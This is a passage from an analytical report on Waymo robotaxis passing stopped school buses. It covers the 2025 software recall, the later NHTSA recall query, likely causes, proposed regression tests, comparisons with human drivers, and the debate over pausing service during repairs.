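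Koopman cites a March 2026 WIRED article about this attempt when he warns that training to fix an edge case might not work. The attempt is weak evidence for his warning. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo describes collecting data with the district on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data should help a car recognise whether a bus's signals are on, but would do little for a car that has recognised the signals and then moves because it calculates that it is in the way.

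A car park also lacks much of what makes the situation hard, such as impatient drivers and children who may cross at any moment. Nobody outside Waymo knows whether the company had trained new software on the data, or installed it, before the later violations.

### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

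This shows that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The period after the update was much longer than the period between the faulty release and the update, and the fleet was growing. Suppose 12 incidents happened in the nine weeks before the update and 18 in the 35 school weeks after it. If the fleet drove two million miles a week in the first period and averaged 3.5 million in the second, the rate would have fallen by nearly 80%, from 0.67 to 0.15 incidents per million miles.

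The real figures could show a larger improvement or none. NHTSA keeps the total confidential in its public summary, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. The query has not yet produced a finding.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, which St-Pierre (2026) also reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. If true, this is good evidence of improvement. Schools were open for roughly 20 weeks between the end of March and early November. By the 3/n rule, no citations in 20 weeks gives a 95% upper bound on the citation rate of 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's average in autumn 2025.

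That calculation assumes that the cameras kept operating and citations were issued as before. Some violations also don't lead to citations. The first known event didn't, and Atlanta has relied more on chance witnesses. NHTSA can settle the matter by comparing Waymo's recordings from before and after March.

### Why the violations continued

The best-supported explanation is that the cars passed stopped school buses for several reasons. A car can fail to recognise the bus's signals, calculate that it is blocking the bus, or get a wrong answer from a person. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Waymo's update included improvements for school buses beyond the main correction, so its engineers had evidently found more than one thing to improve.

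Human error explains the violation on 12 January, but the NTSB has documented only that one case in detail. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and supply video of any incident involving a remote assistant. Those recordings should show how many violations involved a mistake by an assistant.

Koopman suggests a deeper problem, though he says he is speculating. He thinks it may be hard to find training data that removes a bad behaviour once an end-to-end system has learned it. Such systems may struggle with uncommon rules, such as a stop sign having a different meaning on a school bus than on a post.

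The recall report neither confirms nor rules this out, because it doesn't state whether engineers retrained a model or rewrote a rule. It attributes the fault to changed predictions and describes the remedy as a change in priorities. The report does support a related worry, since the August release changed one function and made the cars behave worse around school buses, much like the seesaw problem Liu describes.

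More driving probably accounts for some of the later incidents. The fleet's weekly distance more than doubled within a year, so the number of incidents could rise even if each car improved. Better cameras are the main reason so many reports came from Austin, but they cannot account for a rise within the city, because the district had installed them a year before the August release. Waymo's engineers also saw the rise in their own data.

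The case shows that a company can remove a cause it has identified and still leave the danger in place, which doesn't mean that retraining is useless. NHTSA will have to sort the incidents that followed the update by cause. If many of them repeat the original clash, the repair failed. If they have other causes, Waymo repaired one fault but defined the problem too narrowly.

### Tests that could have caught it

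Regression tests for each new release should include a stopped school bus and require the car to stay still until the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm. The faulty cars often slowed or stopped at first, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the ones that stopped. A 20-second test could also miss the fault if the bus takes 40 seconds to load.

The simulated traffic also has to respond realistically, because the fault arose from a prediction about other vehicles. Testers could vary three things:

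- **the car's approach:** behind the bus, towards it or from a side street
- **the bus's signals:** amber lights, red lights, or red lights with the stop arm out
- **nearby traffic:** none, a vehicle waiting behind the car, vehicles passing the bus, or another priority vehicle

These make 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, few enough to run them all. Each would need many repetitions with small changes in timing. If the car wrongly set off in one run out of 100, testers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, which is easy to do in a simulator.

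Such a list might still omit the condition that mattered most, the software's calculation that the car was in the way, which nobody can observe from the roadside. Engineers who know the software could instead test a general rule that no other function may make the car pass a school bus while its stop arm is out, however the car calculates the disadvantages of waiting. Waymo already has a separate layer that checks proposed paths, and it could enforce this rule.

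The recall report says that Waymo validated the correction successfully but does not describe the tests. NHTSA asked Waymo for all of them, along with every relevant design change since March 2020. Waymo's answers should show whether it lacked a suitable test in August or had one that the faulty release passed.

Waymo needs to test its remote assistants as well as its software, because testing the software would not have prevented the assistant's mistake. It could measure how often assistants are wrong by adding recorded scenes, for which the correct answers are known, to their normal work. It could also require two assistants to agree before a car passes a bus. If each is wrong once in 200 questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 40,000. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because both may misread the same unclear image.

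### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Austin's cameras record human drivers illegally passing school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, down from 10,000 to 12,000 before the district began using the cameras to issue citations. Waymo said in December 2025 that its update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company's safety board had looked at how often people pass buses illegally, but the recall report gives no rate for people or for Waymo's cars.

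School Transportation News calculates that there was one violation for every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin, but one for every four Waymo cars. That makes Waymo's rate 65 times as high per vehicle, but a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. In October 2025, Waymo's fleet of two to three thousand cars was covering about two million miles a week, or perhaps 35,000 to 50,000 miles a year per car. That is three or four times as far as a typical American car drives. Adjusting for mileage reduces the ratio to between 15 and 22.

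Even that is probably too high, since many vehicles in greater Austin rarely enter the school district, while Waymo's cars drive in the city all day. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers.

A sound comparison of robotaxis and human drivers would divide each group's violations by the number of times it met a stopped school bus. If a robotaxi meets 20 times as many stopped buses as the average car, it will have 20 times as many violations even if it is no more likely to pass each one. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many stopped buses each of its cars has encountered. Researchers would need the same figure for human drivers, which they could estimate by counting all the vehicles in a sample of the bus cameras' footage. Nobody has published such a comparison. The available figures suggest that Waymo was worse than human drivers in autumn 2025. They don't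 show how much worse, or how the two compare in late 2026.

Waymo points out that nobody was hurt and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This matters because a distracted driver speeding past a bus is more dangerous than a slow car that sees the children. But there have been too few passes to show that the risk is low. Having no collisions in 34 violations, 25 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, is compatible with a risk of up to about 9% per pass. Michigan Public (2025) reports that, according to the district, a student was still in the road during one of the Austin incidents.

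### Whether to keep driving during a repair

On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Four days later, Topka (2025) of NHTSA asked in an email, published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether the company had paused during those hours or planned to.

Waymo had a case for continuing. It had just updated every car and believed the problem was solved. If its cars are safer than human drivers overall, taking them off the road for eight hours a day could cause some injuries elsewhere. Also, no company could promise that its cars would never break a traffic law.

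In 2026, Waymo instead tightened its cars' weather limits while its engineers worked on a remedy for flooded roads, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving during the construction-zone recall. Both restrictions reduced the danger by keeping cars away from it, so the company didn't have to rely on an unproven fix.

Waymo could have done something similar in Austin without suspending the whole service. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding school buses by using the online apps that track them. Such measures might have been needed only briefly. Suppose the cars had been illegally passing one in every 200 stopped buses they met. After 600 encounters without a violation, Waymo could have been 95% confident that the rate had fallen, and after 6,000 without a violation, that it had fallen by at least nine-tenths. If 100 cars each met two stopped buses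 per school day, they would reach 600 encounters in three days and 6,000 in six weeks.
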